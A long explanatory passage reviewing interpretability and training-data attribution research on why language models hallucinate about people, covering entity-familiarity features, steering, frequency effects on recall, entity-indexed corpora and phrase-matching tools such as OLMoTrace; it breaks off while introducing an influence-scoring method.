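The feature also interfered with recall. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that copy facts to the end of the prompt attended less to the name when the unknown-entity feature was high. This reduction was statistically significant in nine of ten comparisons with steering along random features for Gemma 2 2B, and in all ten for Llama. It was significant in only one for Gemma 2 9B, although the next-best unknown-entity feature did better.

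The steering was very strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the vector it was added to. The results can be erratic, as one published example shows. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered 2B model wrongly answered Berlin. With steering, it declined to answer at strengths of 200 to 400, described him as a professional soccer player at 500 (within the range used in the experiments), and declined again at 600.

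### A default of declining

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million interpretable features and traced which features raised or lowered the activation of others on a given prompt. They then tested the resulting diagrams by changing features in the real model.

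Researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Batkin plays. Features related to sport pushed the model towards naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them, and the model apologized and said it had no record of him. Features that are active in nearly any conversation with a user switch on these "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball", because features for his name activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the default. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a more or less random sport, sometimes chess.

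This would explain why models sometimes invent facts about people they have information on. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-authored the study, the model declined without any intervention. Karpathy's name seems to have been familiar enough to switch off the model's default of declining, even though the model couldn't recall a paper of his.

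The same thing could have happened in Holmen's case if the model's training data contained enough about him to suppress a refusal but not enough to produce a correct answer. This is speculation, since nobody has published a trace of the model that produced the story.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the evidence for the circuit. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Raising the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, whereas raising the corresponding feature in Gemma made that model refuse to answer about a famous player. They also had to raise features well above their levels in the original prompts, and they conclude that they have found only part of the explanation.

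### Whether the model normally uses these features

A feature that changes behaviour at extreme values might do very little at ordinary ones. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had published for Gemma 2 2B, in layers 13 and 15. They reproduced the separation of known from unknown names and the strong steering effect, then repeated the interventions using only values that the features take on real inputs.

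Their main test pairs a question about a known entity, $k$, with a matching question about an unknown one, $u$. The feature has a natural value on each, $v_k$ and $v_u$. "Installation" copies the value from the unknown entity's question into the known entity's question and measures how much more often the model abstains, i.e. gives no substantive answer because of uncertainty or because it rejects the question. If $A(q,v)$ is the average rate of abstention on question $q$ with the feature set to $v$, the result is a fraction of the ordinary gap between the two kinds of question:

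$$\text{installation ratio} = \frac{A(k,v_u) - A(k,v_k)}{A(u,v_u) - A(k,v_k)}$$

Suppose a model abstains on 10% of questions about known entities and 60% of questions about unknown ones. If installation raises the 10% to 15%, the feature accounts for a tenth of the 50-point difference, a ratio of 0.1. "Removal" makes the opposite swap to test whether abstention on unknown entities depends on the feature.

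Neither published feature transferred more than a small fraction of the natural difference. Abstention rose only when Che and Li pushed the unknown-entity feature beyond its natural range. When a prompt used a rare alias for an entity, setting the known-entity feature to its value for the common name did not restore the accuracy that the common name gives. Their tests can detect real effects, because a separately fitted direction for refusing instructions and a set of features for subject-verb agreement both worked at natural values.

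Che and Li also tried the plain difference between the average vectors for known and unknown entities, in case the SAE had picked out the wrong direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the "unknown" value along this direction had a strong effect, but removing it from unknown entities did little, which could mean that other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, installing it had a weak effect and removing it had a stronger one.

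One of Ferrando and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with this audit. When they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. But that intervention affects every position and layer, whereas Che and Li's main test changes the feature only at the name, so the direction might affect refusals mainly at other positions in the prompt. Altering every output matrix could also have side effects unrelated to names.

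The other 2026 replications that Che and Li cite also had mixed results. Galeone and colleagues found that detecting a fabricated entity and steering refusals can involve separate directions. In a Qwen model, Vicentino found that steering a single feature did not improve calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy) and that removing several features together increased hallucination.

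The unknown-entity feature appears to detect unknown entities, and manipulating it appears to be an effective way to control whether Gemma declines to answer, but there is little evidence that the feature is what normally makes Gemma decline. An auditor who reported that Gemma declined to answer about someone "because" the feature was active would be going beyond the evidence.

### Familiarity with Polish names

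In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) used probes, which need no SAE, to study familiarity in twelve newer models. The test set had 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names of similar length. The probe read the model's state at the last token of a question such as "Who is X?", before the model began to answer.

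In the largest model of each of four families, the probe scored a random real entity above a random invented one 86% to 93% of the time (the AUROC), compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that success comes from the names themselves, since a classifier given only their letters reached 79%. The probe does pick up something beyond spelling, but its margin over that classifier is only 7 to 14 percentage points.

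In models that their developers had trained heavily on Polish text, familiarity also rose with popularity. The correlation between a model's familiarity scores and page views was 0.28 to 0.57 on average, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. In Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, it was at most 0.11. Brzezinka also compared two of the Polish models with their versions from before the Polish training. The correlation had risen from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. The signal therefore depends on the training data, but this comparison links it only to the Polish text as a whole and can't show which articles made a particular name familiar.

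Familiarity was also a poor guide to what the models could answer. Qwen3-14B's state separated real from invented names fairly well, yet a strict grader (another language model) marked only 16% of its answers correct even for entities in the most popular tenth. It never declined to answer, and neither did the largest models of the two Polish families, in 1,600 answers each. Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the four that declined. It seemed to be following a policy about people as well as reacting to unfamiliar names, since it refused 52% to 64% of the time for real athletes, writers and musicians but only 3% of the time for cities. Someone who sees only the outputs therefore can't tell from a confident answer or a refusal whether the name was familiar to the model.

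Brzezinka also steered Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction. Pushing well-known athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Pushing obscure and invented athletes towards "familiar" lowered refusals from 73% to 0%, and the model fluently made up biographies for them. Random directions of the same size garbled the output and never produced a refusal.

Brzezinka's pushes were much smaller than those of Ferrando and colleagues. By Brzezinka's formula, the push that made the model refuse for every well-known athlete was about 0.4 times the length of the vector it changed, compared with about twice the length in the earlier work. The smaller size makes the result more persuasive, though Brzezinka applied the push at every position, tested only 42 athletes per group, and did not limit it to naturally occurring values. Brzezinka acknowledges that the result does not establish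 that the model's ordinary representation of familiarity affects its refusals.

### How far to trust an SAE feature

Che and Li's audit concerns what one pair of features does. A broader criticism is that SAE features may not correspond to the model's real units of computation at all. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs could recover the 3,200 known features used to build an artificial dataset. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the data's variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost entirely the most frequent ones.

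On real models, including Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with some components kept at or near random values did about as well on standard tests as fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features were, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model. A feature can therefore look meaningful and pass the usual tests even when training did little to shape it.

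This doesn't refute the entity features, because Ferrando and colleagues chose them for separating actual known and unknown names and checked them on songs not used in the selection. A working detector is useful even if its direction is partly arbitrary. But the criticism does weaken the claim that the feature is the model's concept of an unknown entity. Running the same selection rule on Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs would help test that claim. If those SAEs also produced a feature that separates known from unknown names across all four types, the original discovery would be weaker evidence of how Gemma organizes what it has learned.

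The bias towards frequent features matters more for private people like Holmen. A feature specific to him would be active on very little text, so an SAE would probably miss it. If an auditor searched an SAE for a Holmen feature and found none, they would learn almost nothing about whether the model held information about Holmen.

Adjusting SAE features has also partly restored factual recall. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) further trained three models on question-and-answer sets with different proportions of facts that the models could not already recall. The more unfamiliar facts a set contained, the worse the models became at questions outside it. The researchers found SAE features that rose or fell steadily with that proportion, and adjusting one of them restored part of the lost accuracy. When the same model was instead trained only on familiar facts, it could recall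 between 72% and 87% of the recovered facts. So the damaged models probably still held many of these facts but had trouble retrieving them. However, the researchers chose features and steering strengths by how much they improved accuracy, so the experiment is better evidence of a way to repair recall than of how recall normally works.

### From a familiar name to a true statement

Even a perfect detector of whether a name is familiar to a model would not show whether the model's answer about that name is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data often mentions "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" together. The association helps the model answer correctly that Obama studied in Chicago, but it can also lead the model to answer wrongly that he was born there. In both cases, the name is familiar and the model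 recalls something it has learned.

One study tested Llama 3 8B on 12,293 factual questions and sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the name. The researchers blocked attention from the name and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. They classed an error as "associated" if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, which gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Existing methods for detecting false answers from internal states did well on the unassociated errors, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. On associated errors they scored only 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

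Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the sorting rule selects errors that depend on the name in the same way. But Cheang and colleagues also found similarities that the rule does not guarantee, such as the strength of the model's activity at the name. They also tried further training to make the model decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, while still answering those it got right. It learned to decline for 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones.

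Ferrando and colleagues had some success with a feature they chose for separating correct from incorrect answers, rather than known from unknown names. It reached an AUROC of 0.73 in the chat version of an earlier Gemma model. On ordinary web text, it was most active on statements like "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", which suggests that it tracks uncertainty. It may therefore miss a falsehood that a model has learned thoroughly, because the model need not be uncertain about it.

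Associated errors were also more common for popular subjects. They made up about 1% of all errors in the least popular third of Cheang and colleagues' scale and 29% in the most popular third. Falsehoods about a public figure like Starbuck are therefore more likely than those about Holmen to be based on real associations in the training data, and less likely to be detectable from the model's internal state.

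For Holmen, OpenAI could compare the model's state at his name with its states at many invented Norwegian names. A score well within their range would be decent evidence that the model was guessing. A score far above it would mean the model had probably learned something connected with his name. The comparison would not show whether the model learned this from a local newspaper, a public register or text about somebody with a similar name, or where the claim about the murders came from.

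Blocking attention from his name also wouldn't show whether the model has learned anything about him. The prediction of Trondheim might well change, but that could happen just because the name looks Norwegian.

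## Tracking entities from the training corpus to what a model recalls

To find out what a model's training data contained about Holmen, or anyone else, a developer has to search the data for the name. This is hard because many names are ambiguous and most articles soon switch to a surname or "he". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labelled the entity mentions in English Wikipedia and trained 12 models, with 170 million to one billion parameters, on the text. The labels were not part of the training input. Researchers use them to find which text about an entity a model was trained on, and when.

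### Which Buffalo?

LMEnt gives each entity its identifier from Wikidata, so the Buffalo Bills football team is Q221626 and the city of Buffalo is Q40435. Wikipedia's article on the quarterback Josh Allen uses the word "Buffalo" for both. Three methods propose identifiers for the mentions:

- Hyperlinks come from Wikipedia's editors. "Buffalo Bills" links to the team's page, so it gets a score of 1 for the team. Editors usually link only the first mention in an article, so most mentions have no link.
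- Entity linking uses a trained model that compares the text around a name with short descriptions of candidate entities. Later in the article, where "Buffalo" means the city, it picks the city with a confidence of 0.98.
- Coreference resolution groups phrases in an article that refer to the same thing. It puts "the team", "their" and an earlier "Buffalo" in one group with "Buffalo Bills".

A coreference group has no identifier of its own, so LMEnt takes one from the mentions that the other two methods have labelled. Each mention $m$ in a group $C$ gives some support $s(m,e)$ to a candidate entity $e$. This is the hyperlink or entity-linking score if there is one, and otherwise a score for how closely the mention's wording resembles that of a labelled mention. LMEnt adds up the support and converts the totals into shares:

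$$\text{score}(C,e) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{m \in C} s(m,e)\right)}{\sum_{e'} \exp\left(\sum_{m \in C} s(m,e')\right)}$$

Two candidates with totals of 3 and 1 would score 0.88 and 0.12. The Bills score 1.0 in the group with "the team" because they are the only candidate. A lone candidate always scores 1.0, however weak its support, so the score is not the probability that the label is right.

The labels seem mostly right. Gottesman and colleagues checked 112 mentions by hand and found three errors. In one, the entity linker matched an outlaw named George Kilroy to a science fiction story, with a confidence of 0.91.

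LMEnt labels whole articles before cutting them into chunks, the pieces of text used to train the model. A later chunk may refer to a man only as "Allen", but the label still identifies him because his full name came earlier in the article. The corpus has 10.5 million chunks, with 400 million mentions of more than seven million entities.

Each training step uses a batch of about 33,000 tokens. LMEnt records which chunks were in each batch, so a researcher can find every chunk that mentions an entity and the steps at which the model trained on it. LMEnt also includes copies of each model saved every 1,000 steps. Comparing the copies from before and after the model trained on a chunk narrows down when its answer changed, but can't isolate the effect of one article because the model trains on about 33 million tokens between copies.

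This is a nearly complete training-data lineage, though it doesn't show which documents influenced a given answer.

### Searching by entity instead of by text

Gottesman and colleagues compared entity search with ordinary text search on 1,000 entities. For each entity, they sampled up to 100 of the chunks that each method found and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether the chunks really mentioned it. Entity search found more genuine mentions for 66.3% to 80.4% of entities, depending on which text search method it was compared with.

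The precision of entity search (the share of retrieved chunks that mention the right entity) stayed above 97% as the number of chunks grew. Precision fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search for the full name, and to 27% for a case-insensitive search that also accepted aliases. Aliases lower precision a lot because many are ambiguous. For example, "City of Light" is an alias for Buffalo, but most texts containing that phrase are presumably about Paris.

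The judge had only about 130 characters of text around each mention, so it often couldn't confirm that a word like "his" referred to the right person. This is probably why removing the coreference step made little difference. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence for using hyperlinks and entity linking than for using coreference. Entity linking still worked reasonably well without hyperlinks, which is encouraging for ordinary web text, where names aren't linked to Wikipedia pages.

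A private person like Holmen usually has no Wikidata entry. The entity linker accepts new descriptions without retraining, so a developer could add a description of him. But a short description might not distinguish him from other people with similar names, and the Kilroy error shows that the linker can assign high confidence to a wrong match for an obscure person.

### Which counts predict recall

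How well a model recalls a fact about an entity depends less on how much training text mentions the entity than on how much also contains the fact. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. As this count rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55%.

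Kandpal and colleagues found that human annotators were most accurate on questions about the rarest facts, which is some evidence that these questions are not simply harder. But the annotators had the relevant text in front of them, so their accuracy measures how hard the answers are to look up, not how hard they are to remember.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views in PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J scored 16%, and a much larger version of GPT-3 scored only 19%.

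In LMEnt, the number of chunks that mention both the subject and the answer tracked the one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PopQA better than page views or the number of chunks that mention either one alone. The same was true of three other small open models whose training data went well beyond Wikipedia. Page views, which Brzezinka used to rank the Polish names, are therefore a convenient but fairly weak substitute for counts from a model's training data.

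This may help explain the wrong birthday in noyb's first complaint. A model's training data could include thousands of articles about Schrems's lawsuits but very few that give his date of birth. The model would then have a strong representation of him and little basis for stating his birthday.

LMEnt's largest model answered 66% of PopQA questions correctly when the subject and answer often appeared together in its training text, about the same as two open models of similar size trained on far more text. Across all of PopQA, which mostly asks about rare facts, it scored 7.4%. Larger LMEnt models were better at recalling facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 chunks of training text, but size made little difference for rarer facts.

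### Learning, forgetting and explicit names

How often a fact appears in training doesn't fully determine whether a model retains it. Gottesman and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps. They counted a fact as learned if the model's answer changed from wrong to right during an interval between tests, and as forgotten if it changed from right to wrong. Summed over the intervals, the model learned 8% of the facts that appeared in 1 to 10 chunks during an interval and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000.

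Some of this forgetting is probably noise, since an answer that the model only slightly prefers can flip between two copies. It is also hard to explain why the model learned the most facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate, which scales each update to the weights, was lowest. The best interval varied by kind of fact, coming later for countries than for religions.

How the training text refers to entities may also affect recall. For each fact, the researchers calculated how often the text named both entities explicitly, as in "Donald Trump", instead of using "he" or "the 47th president". Among facts with more than 1,000 shared chunks, explicit naming was more common for those the model answered correctly. The difference was slight for moderately frequent facts and absent for the rarest. This is only a correlation, and the researchers suggest replacing pronouns with names in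 the training text to test whether explicit naming improves recall.

Facts about rare entities are also hard to add after the initial training. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) further trained models on documents with updated facts and found that an entity's frequency in the original training data best predicted whether a model would learn the updated facts. Recall improved briefly for frequent entities and then got worse, while the gains for rare entities were small and short-lived, and no model ever learned the facts about some rare entities. Over 100 passes through the documents, a small Llama model's recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although the model got no worse at predicting the documents themselves.

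These findings suggest it would be hard for OpenAI to fine-tune its model until the results about Holmen are accurate, as noyb requested. Training on many questions and answers about him might work better than training on documents, but OpenAI would need to test recall directly, because low error on the training text would not show that the model had learned the facts.

### When the prompt contradicts the training data

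Training frequency also affects whether a model follows text in its input. Gottesman and colleagues gave the one-billion-parameter model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether it continued with "Rome". They tried up to 50 false answers per question. Each was an entity of the right type (here, a city) that appeared alongside the subject somewhere in the corpus.

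Early in training, after 10,000 steps, the model adopted 58% to 78% of the false answers. After about one pass through the corpus, it was much harder to override when a fact's subject and true answer often appeared together, and remained easiest to override when they rarely did. It also adopted a false answer more often if that answer had seldom appeared with the subject, perhaps because the model had not already learned a different connection between the two.

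Some of the model's answers switched between right and wrong several times over the six training passes. The more often an answer had switched, the easier it was to override at the end.

If these results carry over to retrieval-augmented generation, a retrieved page is most likely to change the answer when the model has learned little about the subject. A correct page about Holmen would then override the murder story fairly easily, but a correct page about a celebrity might not override a falsehood repeated in thousands of training documents.

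The experiment differs greatly from a real search product, though. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, and the prompt contained no reason to treat the false statement as true. It is arguably better for a model not to adopt the claim that Rome is the capital of France.

### When a relation becomes linear

The experiments above measure a model's answers. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, linked training counts to the internal representations. They studied relations such as which instrument a musician plays. If $s$ is the vector for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer and $o$ is the final vector from which the model produces "trumpet", they asked how well this approximation works:

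$$o \approx W s + b$$

The relation is linear to the extent that one matrix $W$ and one vector $b$ work for every musician. The researchers estimated both from eight examples per relation. They then used $W$ and $b$ to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar", and measured how often such edits succeeded.

This success rate rose with the average number of times that a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in training (a correlation of 0.82). Counting only subjects gave a correlation of 0.66, and counting only objects gave 0.59. Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once the average co-occurrence count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether a relation passed the threshold early or late in training.

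These thresholds apply to averages over a whole relation, so they do not mean that a model needs 1,000 documents to learn one person's birthplace. A model can also recall facts without a linear relation. OLMo-7B matched 84% of stars to their constellations, although the pairs appeared together only about 21 times on average and edits succeeded 44% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues also trained a statistical model on OLMo-7B to predict how often an entity appears in the training data from how linear its relations are. They then applied it to GPT-J without using GPT-J's training data. Its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for predictions based only on the language model's accuracy and confidence.

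This gives an auditor who has the weights but not the corpus a very rough way to estimate lineage. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data. The method estimated 5,826 when it started from the fact that she is Prince William's mother, and 131 when it started from the same fact about Prince Harry. An estimate that varies this much for one of the most famous people of the twentieth century would be nearly useless for Holmen. The method was also barely better than guessing when it estimated how often two entities appear together, which matters more for recall.

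### Changing the data and retraining

Facts that appear often in training data differ from rare ones in more than frequency. Authors may state them more plainly, and some are easier to guess. Researchers have to change the documents and retrain the model to find out whether the documents themselves cause recall.

Kandpal and colleagues tested how removing documents from the training corpus affects what a model with 4.8 billion parameters can recall. They chose sets of questions with different numbers of relevant documents, deleted all of those documents (about 30% of the corpus) and trained a second model from scratch on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The difference was small on questions that originally had few, because the first model couldn't answer those either. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which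 made it slightly worse in general.

A method that takes less compute is to start from a saved copy of a partly trained model, change the next stretch of training data and rerun training on only that stretch. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues tried this in *Rewriting History* (2025) on OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion parameters. They picked facts a model had just learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and replaced documents from the stretch just before the model learned them.

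Documents that mentioned both the subject and the object made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Replacing all of them lowered accuracy on the chosen facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Documents that mentioned either entity made up 17% to 44%, and replacing all of them stopped the model from learning those facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case. In the opposite experiment, moving documents that mentioned both entities into an earlier stretch of training made the model learn more of the facts early.

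Documents that mention both entities therefore cause learning, but they are not the only cause. The model might have read the fact before the altered stretch, or pieced it together from several documents. Nadkarni and colleagues also note that a document can contain both names without stating the fact. They had GPT-5 judge samples of the documents that their search methods matched to questions. Only 10% to 61% of the sampled documents were judged to contain enough information to answer the question, depending on the questions and the method. Deleting the documents that support a fact may therefore leave much of what influences the model's recall of it in place. Removing every page that appears to accuse Holmen of a crime, for example, might not stop a model from generating the accusation.

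When the researchers retrained the model on exactly the same data in the same order, the results still differed. They attribute this to noise from spreading the work across many processors. In a second experiment, with multiple-choice questions, they again selected questions that the original model had just learned to answer. Models retrained on the unchanged data got only 78% to 90% of these right.

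Noise like this also makes influence harder to measure. If an answer can change when the data doesn't, comparing one training run that includes a document with one that omits it is not enough to show that the document made the difference. That would take several runs of each kind, and the effect of most single documents would probably still be too small to detect.

### Choosing the more familiar entity

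Changing how often entities appear can also change how a model answers questions about them. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but France appears three times as often in the training corpus. They trained models with 163 million parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and artificial sentences containing correct comparisons. At regular intervals during training, they tested whether the entities' frequency, their order in the question or their true values best predicted the models' choices.

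At first the models chose the entity they had seen more often. Later they tended to choose by position, favouring either the first or the last entity, before they started to choose the correct answer. When comparison data made up 0.01% of the training data or less, the models never got past choosing by position. At 0.1% they went through all three phases, and at 1% they went straight from choosing by frequency to choosing correctly.

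The researchers then selected text in which the entities appeared about equally often. The early preference for frequent entities became much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. This is good evidence that uneven frequencies cause the preference, although selecting different text also changes its topics, for example by removing a lot of American politics.

This preference can cause large numbers of documents to influence an answer without supporting it. If a model picks France over Brazil as the larger country because its training data contains more about France, millions of documents influence that answer, but perhaps none of them contains the claim that France is larger.

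### From small models to commercial ones

LMEnt's models are far smaller than commercial ones and were trained only on an encyclopedia. Commercial models are also trained on web pages, code and much else, and then go through further training that LMEnt's models lack. Some of the findings are more likely than others to apply to commercial models.

The effect of frequency almost certainly does. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models, including some closed commercial ones, for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Models did better on topics with a larger literature. For 16 open models with one billion to 405 billion parameters, the researchers fitted this formula:

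$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

$P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Together, $P$ and $S$ explained 60% of the variation in quality. $S$ is only a proxy for the number of training documents on the topic, since nobody outside the companies can count those documents for the closed models.

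In this formula, a larger model can make up for a smaller literature. Merullo and colleagues similarly found that OLMo-7B needed about a quarter as many joint appearances as OLMo-1B. LMEnt's counts are therefore unlikely to apply to commercial models, which may learn from a handful of documents what a one-billion-parameter model needs hundreds to learn. LMEnt's results don't rule out that ChatGPT learned something about Holmen from a few local news stories.

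The evidence is less clear on how much model size helps with the rarest facts. Size made little difference in LMEnt and PopQA. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM models improved steadily with size, but so slowly that, by their estimate, a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That estimate assumed the training methods of 2022, so it is a poor guide to current models. A more recent survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), still describes failures on rare knowledge as persistent despite scaling.

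The order in which models learn to compare entities also seems to hold at larger scales. Chan and colleagues found the same order in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models with one and seven billion parameters never learned to tell which country is larger, but the two bigger models did. The researchers did not alter these models' training data, so they have no causal evidence at that scale.

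The results on overriding facts in the prompt are the least likely to carry over unchanged to commercial models, because developers train those models to use the documents they receive. The effect of frequency might persist in a weaker form after that training, but LMEnt can't show whether it does.

Outsiders who can't access a commercial corpus can partly make up for it by counting documents in a public one. Kandpal and colleagues compared five public corpora and found that the same facts tended to be common or rare in each, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Counting in a public corpus should therefore work for trivia about famous people, but it is much less reliable for a private person, since a local news site might be in one corpus and missing from another.

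A developer could do better by labelling its own corpus. Labelling LMEnt's 3.6 billion tokens took eight GPUs five days. At the same rate, labelling the roughly four trillion tokens used for OLMo 2 would take 1,000 GPUs about six weeks, which is expensive but feasible for a large company. Entity linking alone would probably cost far less, since Kandpal and colleagues used an older linker to process 2.1 terabytes of text in three weeks on a single 128-core machine.

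With such an index and saved copies of the model, OpenAI could test the two explanations of the Holmen story. It could find the first training step that included a document about him, then ask the copies from before and after that step who he is. If the earlier copy already described a man from Trondheim with three sons, the model would have been guessing from his name. If only the later copy gave those details, that would be good evidence that the model had learned them from text about him, provided it kept giving them when asked again and did not give them for invented Norwegian names.

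## Tracing a statement to training documents by text match and by influence

An index of entities would show OpenAI which training documents mention Holmen, but not which of them, if any, led to the murder story. Researchers trace a statement to training documents mainly by searching the corpus for text that the statement repeats, or by estimating how much each document changed the statement's probability. These methods often return different documents, and only the second is designed to measure influence.

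### Looking up an answer in trillions of tokens

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) highlights phrases in a model's answer that also occur in its training data and shows the documents that contain them. The Allen Institute for AI offers it to users of its open OLMo models. It searches each model's full training data, including the data from later fine-tuning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

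Reading through that much text for every answer would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses infini-gram, a search engine that sorts the text in advance. Infini-gram stores a list of every position in the corpus, in dictionary order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. A search can find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries.

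The sorted list also makes it easy to find the longest match. If an answer contains "Mandelbrot was born in Warsaw in 1924" but the corpus does not, the search still finds where the phrase would go, perhaps between "Mandelbrot was born in Warsaw and" and "Mandelbrot was born in Warsaw on". Because the list is in dictionary order, at least one of these two neighbours shares the longest possible beginning with the phrase. Comparing the phrase with both is enough to show that the longest match is "Mandelbrot was born in Warsaw".

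OLMoTrace looks up the answer from every token onwards, all in parallel, and then chooses what to display:

1. It drops matches that lie inside longer ones, continue past the end of a sentence, or begin or end with part of a word.
2. It multiplies together the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. These are mostly long phrases or phrases with unusual words. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens, or about 23 for an average answer.
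3. It fetches up to ten documents for each match, at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that favours documents containing many of the query's words, especially rare ones. The query here is the user's prompt plus the whole answer.

Finding the matches and fetching the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the relevance of the documents from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50, so users should expect some documents to be only loosely related to the answer.

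### What a shared phrase does not show

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and the user could open the original web page to judge whether it was reliable. This is a good way to check a claim, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the output, or even as supporting evidence or citations for it.

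A document can share a phrase without supporting the claim, because it may quote the phrase to reject it or use it about someone else. If OLMo had generated the Holmen story, "sentenced to 21 years in prison" would probably have matched news reports about other Norwegians. Those reports might have influenced the story, but they would not support it.

A match can't establish that a document caused an answer either, because OLMoTrace compares the finished text with the corpus and doesn't examine the model's internals. Still, some matches are strong evidence of memorization. An answer is unlikely to share thirty unusual words in a row with a single document by coincidence.

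OLMoTrace also misses any document that words the same fact differently. A page that calls Mandelbrot "a native of the Polish capital" supports the answer "Warsaw" but has no phrase that would match it. Aliases and pronouns cause the same problem. So if OLMoTrace finds no match for a false claim, that is only weak evidence that the model made the claim up. LMEnt's entity search would find many of the pages that OLMoTrace misses, but it also returns pages that mention the entity without stating the fact.

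### From gradients to an influence score

The alternative to matching text is to estimate how training on each document changed the model. The gradient for a passage is a list of numbers, one per weight. Each number measures how quickly the model's error on the passage would rise or fall if that weight increased. Training moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient.

Let $g_m$ be the gradient for a training passage and $g_q$ the gradient for a question together with its answer. A training step of size $\eta$ on the passage changes the error on the answer by approximately

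$$\Delta \text{Loss}(q) \approx -\eta \; g_q \cdot g_m$$

The dot product $g_q \cdot g_m$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training on the passage makes the answer more likely if the dot product is positive and less likely if it is negative.

This estimates the effect of adding a passage. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect of removing a passage and retraining the model. They use $g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_m$, where the matrix $H$ (the Hessian) describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. For a model with eight billion weights, $H$ would have 64 quintillion entries, so every practical method approximates it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that the formula also assumes training has reached a true minimum of the error, and developers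 rarely train language models that far.

TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, scores a passage $m$ for an answer $q$ as follows:

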